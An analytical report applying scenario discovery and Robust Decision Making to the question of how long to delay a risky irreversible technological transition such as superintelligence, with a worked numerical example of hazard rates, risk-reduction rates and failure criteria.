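# Scenario discovery for finding where transition delay strategies fail

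## Delay, uncertainty and the search for where a policy fails

Scenario discovery is a technique in policy analysis for finding the conditions under which a plan fails. An analyst runs a model of the plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, marks each run as a success or a failure, and searches the results for a short description of the conditions that distinguish the failures. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan et al., 2015) defines the resulting scenarios as sets of future states of the world in which a policy misses its goals. Analysts have used the technique mostly in water and climate planning. The plan considered here is a society's decision to postpone a large, irreversible technological step that it could take now, because it expects to take the step more safely later.

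Most writing on such delays concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but the problem is more general. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) gives two other examples: biological capabilities that would raise the risk from disease for a short period but lower it permanently, and geoengineering projects that could reduce long-term climate risk but could cause a catastrophe if deployed badly. Here, a *transition* is any one-off, irreversible technological step that may lead to catastrophe or to a much better and safer condition. A *delay policy* is a rule for when to take that step. The simplest is to wait a fixed number of years.

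### State risk and step risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks in his book *Superintelligence*. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the effective altruist discussion site EA Forum, defines both. A state risk comes from being in a particular condition, and it accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. If nobody can deflect asteroids, one of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because the exposure is a year longer. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition, and its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes. Many authors follow the philosopher Toby Ord in calling it a "transition risk", as this report does from here on.

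State risks are a reason to leave the dangerous condition quickly, while a transition risk by itself gives no reason to hurry or to wait. Delay becomes attractive when people can use the time to lower the transition risk, for example through research and testing. But delay also means longer exposure to the *background hazard*, the yearly rate at which other causes destroy whatever is at stake. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares this to the choice facing a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. The operation may kill the patient at once. Without it, the risk of dying on any single day is small, but it accumulates. A better surgeon may become available next year, but the patient may die before then.

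In economics, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) also treats the two kinds of risk separately. Real cases do not always fit the distinction neatly, however. The invention of nuclear weapons was a step, but it created a state risk that has lasted ever since. Bostrom concedes that superintelligence may arrive through many small deployments rather than a single launch, but he assumes a launch date because it makes the structure of the choice easier to see.

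### Why a best-guess date is fragile

The obvious way to choose a date is to estimate the background hazard and how fast waiting lowers the transition risk, then calculate when another year of safety work no longer justifies another year of exposure to the hazard. Binder does this for superintelligence, in a model where only humanity's survival counts. If the transition risk falls at a continuous rate of 10 percent a year and the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, the model implies that society should go ahead once the transition risk is down to about 1 percent. If the risk today is 20 percent, that takes about 30 years.

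If the hazard is instead 1 percent a year, the acceptable transition risk rises to about 9 percent and the best wait shrinks to about eight years. A society that still waits 30 years has roughly a 73 percent chance of surviving, compared with 84 percent if it waits eight. Overestimating safety progress causes a different problem. If the transition risk falls by only 2 percent a year, a society that waits 30 years expecting a 1 percent risk will face 11 percent when it makes the transition.

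Both errors are plausible. Binder calls any quantitative estimate of the acceptable risk "necessarily very speculative" and adds that the parties may reasonably use different hazards. A government that fears nuclear war and cares most about its own survival faces a higher yearly hazard than humanity as a whole, so it has reason to accept a riskier transition.

The value of success is also disputed. Bostrom's 2026 paper considers only people now alive, and begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. If these people can expect another 40 years without superintelligence and about 1,400 if the launch succeeds, launching immediately lengthens their lives on average as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 97 percent. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to about one third. When Bostrom lets the launch date vary, the best delay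 ranges from zero to forever, though for most settings it is months or a few years. Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because little waiting is needed, and very slow progress does too because waiting achieves little. Delays are longest at intermediate rates of progress. A person who has overestimated the rate of progress therefore cannot tell from that alone whether the chosen date is too early or too late.

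Counting future generations changes the answer again: Bostrom himself found in 2003 that even very long delays can then be best if they lower the risk of extinction. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the 2026 paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Part of this disagreement is about whose interests the calculation should include, so better data on the hazard would not settle it.

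Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, use the term *deep uncertainty* for situations in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities of its inputs. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, took the phrase from a talk on climate policy by the economist Kenneth Arrow, and their definition also includes disagreement about how to value the outcomes. The decision to delay a transition involves all of these problems. People can still know something under deep uncertainty. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts of human-level AI, finds that the range of estimates has narrowed and the dates have moved closer, but that experts still disagree on substantive grounds and may continue to until events decide the matter.

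One response is to still choose a single date, but more cautiously, for example by picking the one whose worst shortfall across all the futures under consideration is smallest. This date is a *robust optimum*, and it does not depend on a best guess about the future. But a decision maker who has only the date cannot tell which conditions would make it a bad choice, or how anyone would notice that those conditions had arrived. Scenario discovery starts from those two questions.

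### From exploratory modelling to scenario discovery

The method grew out of frustration with large military simulations. *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1992), a RAND note written for the US Army, tells the fictional story of a combat model meant to include everything. The model grows to several million lines of code and needs hundreds of thousands of inputs, so its operators can run only a few cases. Critics find results that make no sense. The project fails because the model is too unwieldy, and work on a successor begins immediately.

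Bankes argued that the builders had confused two uses of a model. Engineers can test some models against experiments and then rely on them for predictions. Most systems that matter to policymakers allow no such test, so running a model of one is a computational experiment that yields information about the model itself. These runs can still be useful because they show what a set of assumptions implies, which sometimes surprises the people who made them. *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993) is the standard statement of this practice, called *exploratory modelling*, which uses computational experiments to help people reason about systems under significant uncertainty. Bankes added that people must establish by argument, outside the model, whether an insight gained from it bears on a real problem. This condition applies to all later work built on the idea.

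The 2003 RAND book turned exploratory modelling into a procedure for choosing policies, with sustainable development over the twenty-first century as its test case. It used a simple simulation to generate many possible futures, tried one strategy after another against them, and found that no fixed strategy performed acceptably in all of them. The strategy it eventually favoured set ten-year environmental milestones and adjusted policy every year to reach them, unless the cost became too high. Even this strategy did poorly in a few futures, which the book described as a wager that decision makers would be accepting if they chose not to hedge further.

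At that stage the analysts identified the bad futures largely from plots of the results and computer searches for worst cases. They had no standard way to turn thousands of failed runs into a rule a person could read. In 2007 David Groves and Robert Lempert published a method for this, which became known as *scenario discovery*, the term Benjamin Bryant and Lempert used in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2010). The usual tool is the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM, an algorithm that trims the space of futures until the remaining region is dense in failures.

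### The cycle of Robust Decision Making

Scenario discovery is normally one stage in a longer process that RAND calls *Robust Decision Making* (RDM). *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes RDM as running the analysis "backward". Analysts start with a proposed plan and look for the conditions under which it would fail, rather than following the conventional approach of first seeking agreement on a forecast and then deriving the best plan from it. The stated advantage is that people who will never agree on a forecast can still examine the same plan together.

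Their example of terrorism insurance illustrates the stages. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American insurers stopped covering commercial property against terrorism, and in 2002 Congress passed a law requiring the government to share very large losses. By 2007 Congress had to decide whether to renew it.

1. **Frame the decision.** The question was whether renewal would save or cost taxpayers money. The uncertainties included the size and type of future attacks, the behaviour of insurance companies, and the willingness of a future Congress to compensate owners who had no cover. Nobody could predict that last item, so the analysts let it range from 0 to 100 percent of uninsured losses.
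2. **Run the model.** They calculated the costs for thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain parameters.
3. **Find the failures.** Two of the 17 parameters did most to separate the cases in which the law saved money from those in which it did not. One was the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, about twice those of 2001. The other was the share of uninsured losses that Congress would pay.
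4. **Weigh the trade-offs.** With the results plotted on those two axes, renewal was cheaper for taxpayers over a very wide range of assumptions. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had reached the opposite conclusion, because both had assumed that Congress would pay the uninsured nothing.
5. **Revise the plan and repeat.** The insurance study compared renewal with expiry and did not redesign the law. In a separate study for a Californian water agency, regular monitoring and a few early investments cut the number of high-cost cases from about 120 in 200 to 25.

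Congress renewed the law. The analysts themselves claim that their work contributed significantly to the debate, so the claim is weak evidence of influence. The example is better evidence for the narrower point that two government bodies had fixed one doubtful input at a single value, when almost any other value would have reversed their answer.

In the framing stage for a delay policy, the analyst would record the proposed wait, the result it has to achieve and the inputs in dispute. Each *future* in the model is then one combination of values for those inputs. The search might find that a 30-year wait fails mainly where the background hazard is high and safety progress is slow. Two people who disagree about the hazard may then learn that their disagreement affects the decision only if progress is slow. The finding would also suggest a revision, such as ending the wait early when a *signpost*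 appears, meaning an observable sign that the world is entering the conditions in which the policy fails. The analyst then has to test the revised policy from the beginning, because it may fail in futures where the original did not.

### Applications to risky transitions

The reference page *Scenario discovery* lists applications in climate adaptation, climate mitigation and water management. A limited search in December 2026, mainly of recent preprints, found no published study that applies the technique to a model of when to make a risky transition. Such work may exist elsewhere but seems uncommon. Several papers from 2026 come close, all on pauses in AI development.

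The closest work is *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which examines when a pause can keep the hazard below a ceiling and still let development finish by a deadline. A pause meets both requirements if it begins before the hazard exceeds the ceiling, lasts long enough to make resumed development safe, and ends within the available lead. In one worked case, with a ceiling of 0.0492 a month, a 12-month pause fails whenever it starts. This tests where a policy fails, and an exact condition like this is better than a statistical search when the model is simple enough to allow one. Scenario discovery becomes useful when the model has too many interacting inputs for anyone to write the condition down.

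*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) tests how the results of a pause model change when one assumption changes. If the leading developer pauses alone, the longest pause before its rival overtakes it is 12.0 months when a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months, and 11.9 months when it lasts 36. This is weaker evidence of a robust result than it may appear, because both calculations fix the rival's catch-up time at 12 months. A search for failures would vary takeoff length and catch-up time together. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) maps the conditions under which two rival states would each find a mutual pause on superintelligence rational. These conditions broaden as the winner's advantage shrinks, and also when both states are moderately unsure that superintelligence is possible. The map does not show whether the pause would leave the world safer.

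Because there is no published case to follow, the coming sections share an example invented for this report. Its numbers are chosen to make the method easy to check by hand and are not estimates of the risk from any actual technology.

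## Writing the delay decision as a model

To find where a delay policy fails, analysts need a model that can run the same policy through many futures. RDM analysts prepare one by sorting the parts of the problem into four groups, called XLRM. Exogenous uncertainties (X) are factors outside decision makers' control that may determine whether a strategy succeeds. Policy levers (L) are the near-term actions decision makers can take. Relationships (R) are the equations or rules that connect actions and uncertainties to results. Measures (M) are the standards people use to rank those results.

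The groups can be very uneven. RAND's 2003 study of sustainable development listed uncertainties ranging from economic growth and environmental resilience to the values of future decision makers, but its analysis began with a single lever, a pollution tax meant to speed up cleaner innovation. The study gives this lack of levers as the main reason its results could not support actual policy conclusions, and the same caution applies to a model whose only lever is a date. Lempert's chapter in the handbook *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (edited by Marchau and colleagues, 2019) places XLRM in the framing stage of RDM. Analysts may return to this stage whenever the results suggest a different framing.

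For a delay policy, the sorting looks like this:

| Group | In the delay model |
|---|---|
| Uncertainties (X) | The background hazard, h; the transition risk today, p0; the rate at which waiting lowers that risk, r; the value of a successful transition, V |
| Levers (L) | The length of the wait, T years |
| Relationships (R) | Equations that turn h, p0, r, V and T into a result |
| Measures (M) | The chance of arriving safely, or the expected years of life |

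V belongs partly under X and partly under M. How long people would live after a successful transition is a question of fact, so it goes under X. Whether the lives of people not yet born should count is a question of values, so it goes under M, where RAND also put the discount rate. The risk-reduction rate, r, is also hard to classify, because a society can try to raise it by putting more effort into safety. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, researchers learn faster during a pause if they devote a larger share of their computing power to safety, provided the extra computing helps. The model below treats r as beyond anyone's control, so it can test the length of a delay but not how well a society uses the time.

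### The chance of arriving safely

Binder's 2021 model counts only whether humanity gets through. It has to survive the wait and then survive the transition. If the hazard is a constant h per year, the chance of surviving T years is exp(−hT), where exp(x) stands for the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Meanwhile the transition risk falls from p0 to p0·exp(−rT). Multiplying the two chances of survival gives the chance of safe arrival:

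S(T) = exp(−hT) × (1 − p0·exp(−rT))

To find the best wait, compare going now with waiting slightly longer. Call the transition risk at that moment p. A further year of waiting costs about a fraction h of the chance of safe arrival, because the world may not last the year. It also cuts the transition risk by about r × p, which raises the chance of a successful transition, 1 − p, by a proportion rp/(1 − p). Waiting pays as long as this gain exceeds h. The gain and the cost are equal when the transition risk is

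p* = h/(h + r)

Society should therefore wait until p has fallen to p* and then go. This takes ln(p0/p*)/r years, where ln is the natural logarithm. With Binder's inputs, h = 0.1 percent and r = 10 percent, p* is 0.001/0.101, or about 1 percent. With steady progress, the condition holds at only one date. If progress stalled and later resumed, it could hold at several dates, and the analyst would have to compare them.

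When p0 is already below p*, it is best to go at once. When p0 is 20 percent, waiting helps only if r is more than four times h. The multiple of four is the odds of success today, 80 to 20.

In Binder's model, it is never optimal to postpone the transition forever. A constant hazard eventually destroys everything, so even a transition with a 99 percent risk of catastrophe is better than none. This conclusion depends on ignoring the value of the years before the transition.

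### The running example

In the running example, the transition risk starts at 20 percent and the policy under test is to wait 20 years. In the reference case, h is 0.3 percent, r is 5 percent, and V is so large that only safe arrival matters. Then hT is 0.06 and rT is 1, so the chance of surviving the wait is exp(−0.06), or 94.2 percent, and the transition risk falls to 20 percent × exp(−1), or 7.4 percent. The chance of safe arrival is 0.942 × 0.926, or about 87.2 percent.

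| Wait (years) | Chance of surviving the wait | Transition risk at the end | Chance of safe arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 97.0% | 12.1% | 85.3% |
| 20 | 94.2% | 7.4% | 87.2% |
| 25 | 92.8% | 5.7% | 87.5% |
| 40 | 88.7% | 2.7% | 86.3% |

The best time to transition is when the transition risk reaches 0.003/0.053, or 5.7 percent, which takes about 25 years. The 20-year policy does only about 0.2 percentage points worse. If the reference case is right, the exact date hardly matters, because any wait between 15 and 35 years comes within one percentage point of the best result.

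The inputs matter more. If the hazard is 1 percent instead of 0.3 percent, the 20-year policy gives a 75.8 percent chance of safe arrival, which is worse than the 80 percent from going today. Slow progress can also make the policy worse than going today. With the original hazard but an r of only 1 percent, the chance is 78.8 percent. Whether either result counts as a failure depends on the failure criterion, which the analyst still has to choose.

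### What success is worth

Bostrom's 2026 model also counts the years that people live while they wait. In the notation used here, the expected number of years of life is

E(T) = (1 − exp(−hT))/h + V·S(T)

The first term is the expected number of years before the transition. It is somewhat less than T because the hazard may occur during the wait. The second term is the value of a successful transition multiplied by the chance of reaching it.

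An extra year of waiting now has a benefit of its own, namely a year of ordinary life. This lowers the transition risk at which it is best to go:

p* = (h/(h + r)) × (1 − 1/(hV))

1/h is the number of years people can expect without the transition, so hV compares life after a successful transition with life without one. If V is no larger than 1/h, even a successful transition is no better than staying put, and the best choice in the model is never to launch. With V at 1,400 years and 1/h at 40, the second bracket is Bostrom's 97 percent limit for a choice between launching now and never. The option to wait multiplies that limit by h/(h + r). If safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, the limit drops to less than 19 percent. Someone who would take an enormous risk rather than give up the transition may therefore still have good reason to refuse a much smaller one this year.

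The formula also shows why the effect of V saturates. V appears only in the term 1/(hV), which shrinks towards zero as V grows. In the reference case of the running example, 1/h is about 333 years, and the best wait changes with V as follows:

| V (years of life as it is now) | Acceptable transition risk | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 333 or less | none | never go |
| 400 | 0.9% | 61 years |
| 1,000 | 3.8% | 33 years |
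| 10,000 | 5.5% | 26 years |
| Unlimited | 5.7% | 25 years |

Bostrom makes the same point about the quality of life. The timing changes little if we assume that life after the transition would be 1,000 or even 10,000 times better instead of assuming a more modest improvement. Once success is worth much more than the status quo, the main concern is to maximise the chance of achieving it. An analyst therefore need not spend much time here on whether V is 10,000 or 10 million years. But a V of 1,400 years is large for a person with 40 years to live and modest for a civilisation that could otherwise expect to last 1,000.

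Discounting the future acts like an addition to h, which favours launching sooner, but it also shrinks V, which favours waiting. For a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, Bostrom finds that a 3 percent discount rate lengthens the best delay from about eight months to 2.6 years. At that rate, the 1,400 years after a successful launch are worth about 33 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, however, the best choice is to launch immediately. A different discount rate can therefore move the date in either direction, depending on how good people believe life will be afterwards.

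### How the rate of progress affects the wait

The formula for the best wait, ln(p0/p*)/r, explains Bostrom's finding that both very fast and very slow safety progress favour going early. A higher rate of progress, r, lowers the acceptable risk, p*, because waiting reduces risk faster, but it also brings the transition risk down to p* sooner. Raising r mainly makes it worthwhile to wait at all when progress is slow, and mainly shortens the wait when progress is fast.

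In the running example, with h at 0.3 percent, waiting is pointless if r is below 1.2 percent. The best wait is 21 years when r is 2 percent and peaks at about 27 years when r is near 3.5 percent. It then falls to 19 years when r is 10 percent and seven years when r is 50 percent.

Bostrom's results for an initial risk of 20 percent follow the same pattern with much shorter waits. Immediate launch is best if the risk falls by 1 percent a year or less. The best delay is about eight months if the risk falls by 10 percent a year, 2.6 years at 50 percent and 1.3 years at 90 percent. At 99 percent, which Bostrom includes as a perhaps unrealistic extreme, the best delay is still more than nine months.

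These figures are the fraction of the risk that disappears each year, whereas r is a continuous rate. An annual fraction g converts to r = −ln(1 − g), so a fall of 10 percent a year corresponds to an r of 10.5 percent, and a fall of 50 percent to an r of 69 percent. Even at low rates, the difference can change the answer noticeably. With an r of exactly 10 percent, Bostrom's eight-month delay would be about three and a half months.

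### Whose loss the hazard measures

That sensitivity comes from Bostrom's choice of hazard, which is the mortality of people now alive. Global life expectancy is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, which leaves roughly 40 years, or a hazard of 2.5 percent a year. Four times 2.5 percent is 10 percent, so waiting is barely justified when risk falls by 10 percent a year. At 9 percent, Bostrom's formula recommends immediate launch.

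A decision maker who cares only about human extinction would use a much lower hazard. The table compares the two views, keeping the initial risk at 20 percent and the annual fall at 10 percent:

| What is at stake | h | V | Acceptable risk | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lives of people now alive | 2.5% | 1,400 years | 18.6% | About 8 months |
| The survival of humanity | 0.1% | Very large | 0.9% | About 29 years |

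Both rows describe the same technology and the same safety progress. They differ because most deaths do not threaten humanity's survival. By Bostrom's figure, about 170,000 people die every day, and those deaths count in the first row but not the second. Bostrom deliberately leaves analysis from the standpoint of humanity's long-term survival to future work, so the eight-month result cannot settle the question for someone who gives weight to future generations.

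If an analyst let h range from 0.1 to 2.5 percent in a single set of futures, the results of the later search would mix uncertainty about the world with disagreement about values. A failure at the high end might mean only that the analyst had switched to counting individual deaths. It is clearer to choose the measure first and then vary h within the range that makes sense for it. The running example uses the survival of humanity as its measure.

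Even people who count only their own lives would choose different launch dates. Bostrom notes that the old and the ill should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy. In the same model, a person with 60 years left would wait about four years, while someone with ten years left would launch at once and accept any risk up to about 48 percent.

The gap between private and common interests also leads Binder to warn that publishing safety research could leave humanity worse off. A government facing a 1 percent yearly hazard of its own would launch once the transition risk fell to 9 percent, while humanity as a whole should wait until it fell to 1 percent. A newly published safety technique that cut the risk from 12 to 8 percent would then prompt the government to launch at once. This argument assumes that the risk would otherwise have stayed above the government's limit for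 a long time. If it was already falling by 10 percent a year, it would have reached 9 percent within three years, and the technique would only bring forward a launch that was already coming.

### What supports the inputs

The individual mortality rate is the best-supported of these numbers, because it comes from population statistics. The evidence on extinction is much thinner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate their model with a present hazard of about 0.1 percent a year, which they did not estimate themselves but chose to match an often-cited figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change. For natural causes alone, they cite a 2019 estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that puts the hazard below 1 in 870,000 a year. That estimate is based on the record of large natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammal species.

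These figures differ by a factor of almost 900. In the running example, with r at 5 percent, the best wait is less than four years if h is 1 percent, about 46 years if h is 0.1 percent, and about 180 years if natural causes are the only danger. The natural limit is probably too low for a wait that begins now, since it leaves out nuclear war and engineered pathogens. But the record does not establish the upper end of the range, because technologies that could destroy humanity have existed for only a short time.

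Nobody seems to have published a measurement of r. Bostrom tries annual reductions from zero to 99 percent to cover the possibilities. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* shows how much r matters, using a model in which research also lowers the exposure during the pause. If research cuts the exposure at a continuous rate of 10 percent a month, a 12-month pause adds only as much exposure as seven months at the original rate. If research achieves nothing, the pause adds the full 12 months of exposure and brings no benefit. The range for r should therefore include values near zero, even if the people proposing the delay find them implausible.

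Bostrom calculates his V of 1,400 years from present mortality data. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have a yearly mortality of about 0.05 to 0.08 percent, and a person who kept that rate for life could expect to live roughly 1,400 years. The uncertainty is whether superintelligence would keep mortality that low. If success added only 20 years, V would be 60, and the best delay in the eight-month case would grow to almost 11 years.

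V would also be smaller if the transition left serious dangers in place. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a world run by transformative AI that does nothing to reduce existential risk. In that world, faster growth raises the yearly hazard of extinction. In a version where that hazard levels off, a planner with a risk-aversion coefficient above one accepts very little of it, however fast the economy grows. Great wealth after the transition therefore justifies a large V only if it lasts.

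### When speed lowers the risk

A more basic challenge to delay is that slower development may increase total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with a model in which the yearly hazard depends only on the level of technology. Total risk is the sum, over all levels, of the yearly hazard multiplied by the time spent there, so faster development lowers it by shortening the time at every level. If a dangerous period with a 0.3 percent yearly hazard lasts 100 years, the chance of surviving it is 74 percent. If society passes through the same stages in 50 years, the chance is 86 percent. The hazard may rise sooner on the faster path, so people could believe that speed was making the world less safe even though it was reducing total risk.

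The argument requires the hazard to fall towards zero at advanced levels of technology. Otherwise catastrophe is certain eventually, however fast technology advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect this fall. As people become richer, they have more to lose and will give up more consumption for safety. With their illustrative numbers, humanity has about a 65 percent chance of long-run survival, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. This small gain depends on people valuing extra consumption much less as they grow richer and on policy responding well.

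The argument also requires every influence on the hazard to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety tools improve over time, however fast the dangerous technology advances. Accelerating only the dangerous technology can then reduce the chance of long-run survival to zero. In the delay model, the risk-reduction rate r plays the role of this improvement over time. If r is zero, waiting only adds exposure, and their case for speed still applies. If r is well above zero, risk falls as time passes, and the case for going at once can fail.

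They also consider risks that come from developing a technology rather than from living with it. If each new technology carries a fixed risk whenever it arrives, developing it sooner doesn't change the total risk, but stopping development for good would avoid it. The delay model lies between these cases, because its transition risk depends on when society makes the transition.

The abstract of a December 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper states that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This applies to technology as a whole, and a society could postpone one dangerous step while still developing vaccines and other protections. But other dangerous technologies may also arrive during the wait. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delaying advanced AI by another year might still reduce total risk,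 but that a delay of hundreds or thousands of years would probably be unwise. With diminishing returns to safety research, the yearly benefit would eventually fall below the added risk from inventions such as self-replicating nanotechnology. In that case h would rise during the wait, and a model with a constant h would make long delays look safer than they are.

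## Deciding what counts as failure and which futures to test

Each run of the delay model produces a number, such as a 75.8 percent chance of safe arrival, and the analyst needs a rule for calling that number a success or a failure. The obvious standards for judging a 20-year wait are going now, never going, going on the best available date, and meeting a fixed minimum.

### Four failure criteria

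The least that supporters of a delay can promise is that it beats not delaying. By this standard the wait fails if going now would give more expected years of life, which happens when

V × (0.8 − S) > (1 − exp(−20h))/h

S is the chance of safe arrival after a 20-year wait, and 0.8 is the chance if society goes today. The left side is what society loses if waiting has made safe arrival less likely. The right side is the ordinary life people can expect during the wait, which is 16 to 20 years for the hazards used below. If S is above 0.8, the wait cannot fail, whatever V is.

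This test suits a debate between people who want to go ahead and people who want to wait, and it does not require finding the best date. It is also lenient. With h at 1 percent, r at 10 percent and V at 1,000 years, going now is worth 800 expected years and the 20-year wait is worth 815, so the wait passes even though a nine-year wait would have been worth 848.

People who doubt that the transition is worth making will want to compare waiting with never going. The wait fails if V × (1 − p) is less than 1/h, the years expected without the transition, where p is the transition risk that remains after 20 years. The remedy is then to wait longer or give up the transition. If the wait is instead worse than going now, it is too long.

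A 20-year wait cannot fail both tests in the same future. Its expected value is a weighted average of 1/h and V × (1 − p). Because p has fallen below 20 percent, V × (1 − p) exceeds the 0.8 × V that going now would give. If 1/h is larger still, both values exceed 0.8 × V, and so does their average. An analyst who labels both kinds of result "failure" is therefore using the search algorithm to find one description of two separate regions that call for opposite changes.

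Another option is an absolute floor, such as a 70 percent chance of safe arrival. In *Tough enough?*, a philosophical assessment of the decision rule associated with RDM, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) favour fixed thresholds, especially where the danger is a catastrophe. If a runaway greenhouse effect were going to leave the Earth uninhabitable, they argue, people would call it a catastrophe even if they learned at the same moment that it could no longer be prevented, because how bad it is does not depend on how much better the alternatives were.

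RDM analysts usually set a limit on *regret* instead, meaning how far a policy falls short of the best available policy in the same future. RAND's 2003 book defended regret because decision makers want choices that will not look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad object that regret depends on which options are on the list. Suppose h is 1 percent, r is 10 percent, and the only options are going now and waiting 20 years. Waiting gives a 79.7 percent chance of safe arrival, only 0.3 percentage points less than going now. If someone then proposes an eight-year wait, which gives 84.0 percent, the regret of the 20-year wait rises to 4.4 points. Under a one-point limit, the 20-year wait passed before the new option was added and now fails, although its chance of safe arrival is the same. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to a spoiler candidate in an election, and point out that analysts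 can split any policy into as many variants as they like.

The objection is weaker when the only choice in the model is a date, because the analyst can compare the wait with every possible date. But it would be strong again if the list of options included different ways of using the time.

Some analysts set the failure threshold from their own model results. In *Belief-Informed Robust Decision Making (BIRDM)*, Ciullo, Domeneghetti and colleagues (2022) studied flood protection along the river Po in northern Italy. For each flood-prone area, they counted a run as a failure if the damage was in the top quarter of the model's results with the existing levees. This gives the search algorithm plenty of failures to work with, but it can't show whether the existing levees are acceptable, because about a quarter of their runs fail by definition and the threshold moves whenever the analysts change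 the set of futures.

### The 64 futures

The running example fixes today's transition risk at 20 percent and the wait at 20 years, and tries four values for each of the other three inputs. The hazard, h, is 0.1, 0.3, 1 or 2 percent a year. The risk-reduction rate, r, is 1, 2, 5 or 10 percent a year. V is 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 years. Each combination is one future, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 futures.

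The lowest hazard is the figure Trammell and Aschenbrenner adopted. The highest would give humanity only a two-thirds chance of lasting 20 years. Few people would defend that as an estimate, but a stress test can include it. The lowest V, 100 years, is below 1/h when h is 0.1 or 0.3 percent, so the set includes futures in which even a successful transition is disappointing.

Each cell in the table gives the chance of safe arrival after 20 years, followed by the values of V at which the wait is worse than going now.

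| h | r = 1% | r = 2% | r = 5% | r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82.0%; none | 84.9%; none | 90.8%; none | 95.4%; none |
| 0.3% | 78.8%; 10,000 and above | 81.6%; none | 87.2%; none | 91.6%; none |
| 1% | 68.5%; 1,000 and above | 70.9%; 1,000 and above | 75.8%; 1,000 and above | 79.7%; 10,000 and above |
| 2% | 56.1%; all four | 58.0%; all four | 62.1%; all four | 65.2%; 1,000 and above |

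We can check one cell by hand. If h is 1 percent and r is 5 percent, waiting lowers the chance of safe arrival by 4.15 percentage points and provides 18.1 expected years of ordinary life. Waiting is worse than going now if V exceeds 18.1/0.0415, or about 437 years, so it fails at 1,000 and above.

The wait fails in 28 of the 64 futures. It fails in 3 when V is 100, 7 when V is 1,000, and 9 at each of the two higher values, where V no longer makes any difference. Grouped by hazard instead, the counts are 0, 2, 11 and 15. The other criteria give different counts. In this table, regret is the shortfall in the chance of safe arrival compared with the best possible date.

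| Failure criterion | Failures out of 64 | Where they occur |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than going now | 28 | Mostly where h is 1% or 2% |
| Worse than never going | 16 | V = 100 with h up to 1%; V = 1,000 with h = 0.1% |
| Safe arrival below 70% | 20 | h = 2%; also h = 1% with r = 1% |
| Safe arrival below 85% | 48 | Everywhere except h up to 0.3% with r of 5% or more |
| Regret above 5 points | 24 | h = 2%; also h = 1% with r up to 2% |
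| Regret above 1 point | 48 | h of 1% or more; h = 0.1% with r up to 5%; h = 0.3% with r = 1% |

The 70 percent floor and the comparison with going now mostly identify the same failures. Of the 20 futures that miss the floor, 18 are also among the 28 that fail the comparison. The floor doesn't depend on V, the value of a successful transition, so people who disagree about that value can still use it.

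With the floor raised to 85 percent, no date would have met it in 44 of the 48 failures, so changing the length of the wait could not have prevented them. The catastrophe argument for fixed thresholds may still be right about how to describe such futures, but someone who wants to know where to revise the policy learns little from a failure that every date would share.

In 12 of the 48 failures under the one-point regret limit, all with h at 0.1 percent, the 20-year wait is too short. A comparison with going now cannot detect this problem. From here on, the running example counts a wait as a failure if it is worse than going now. This criterion tests whether the delay was worth having, and every failure under it is caused by a wait that is too long.

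### How real studies choose their futures

A full grid is practical only for a few inputs. Four values for each of the 17 parameters in RAND's terrorism insurance study would have produced about 17 billion combinations. A grid is also coarse. At r = 5 percent and a large V, the 64 futures show only that the wait starts to fail at a hazard between 0.3 and 1 percent.

Most analysts therefore draw a sample, usually with a Latin hypercube design. As *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) explains, this method divides the range of each input into as many equal intervals as there are runs and takes one value from each interval. The computer then shuffles the values of each input separately and combines them into futures. A sample of 64 runs would test 64 different hazards rather than four. The design guarantees even coverage of each input, but not of their combinations. For 4,500 runs of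 their flood model, Ciullo and colleagues instead used a Sobol sequence, which spreads points more evenly than random draws do.

The standard method samples each input uniformly across its range and independently of the others. *Low-regret Strategies for Energy Systems Planning in a Highly Uncertain Future* (2025) does this for uncertain prices and demands, and *REDS* (2019), a paper on a new search method, describes uniform sampling as the typical response to deep uncertainty.

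What counts as uniform sampling depends on the scale the analyst picks. On a linear scale from 0.1 to 2 percent, just over half the sampled hazards are above 1 percent. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling gets the same share of the sample, fewer than a quarter are. For V, a linear sample between 100 and 100,000 years would put less than 1 percent of futures below 1,000 years, while a logarithmic sample would put a third of them there. If V is very large, the 20-year wait fails in about 68 percent of futures when the analyst samples h and r uniformly on linear scales, and in about 45 percent on logarithmic scales with the same limits.

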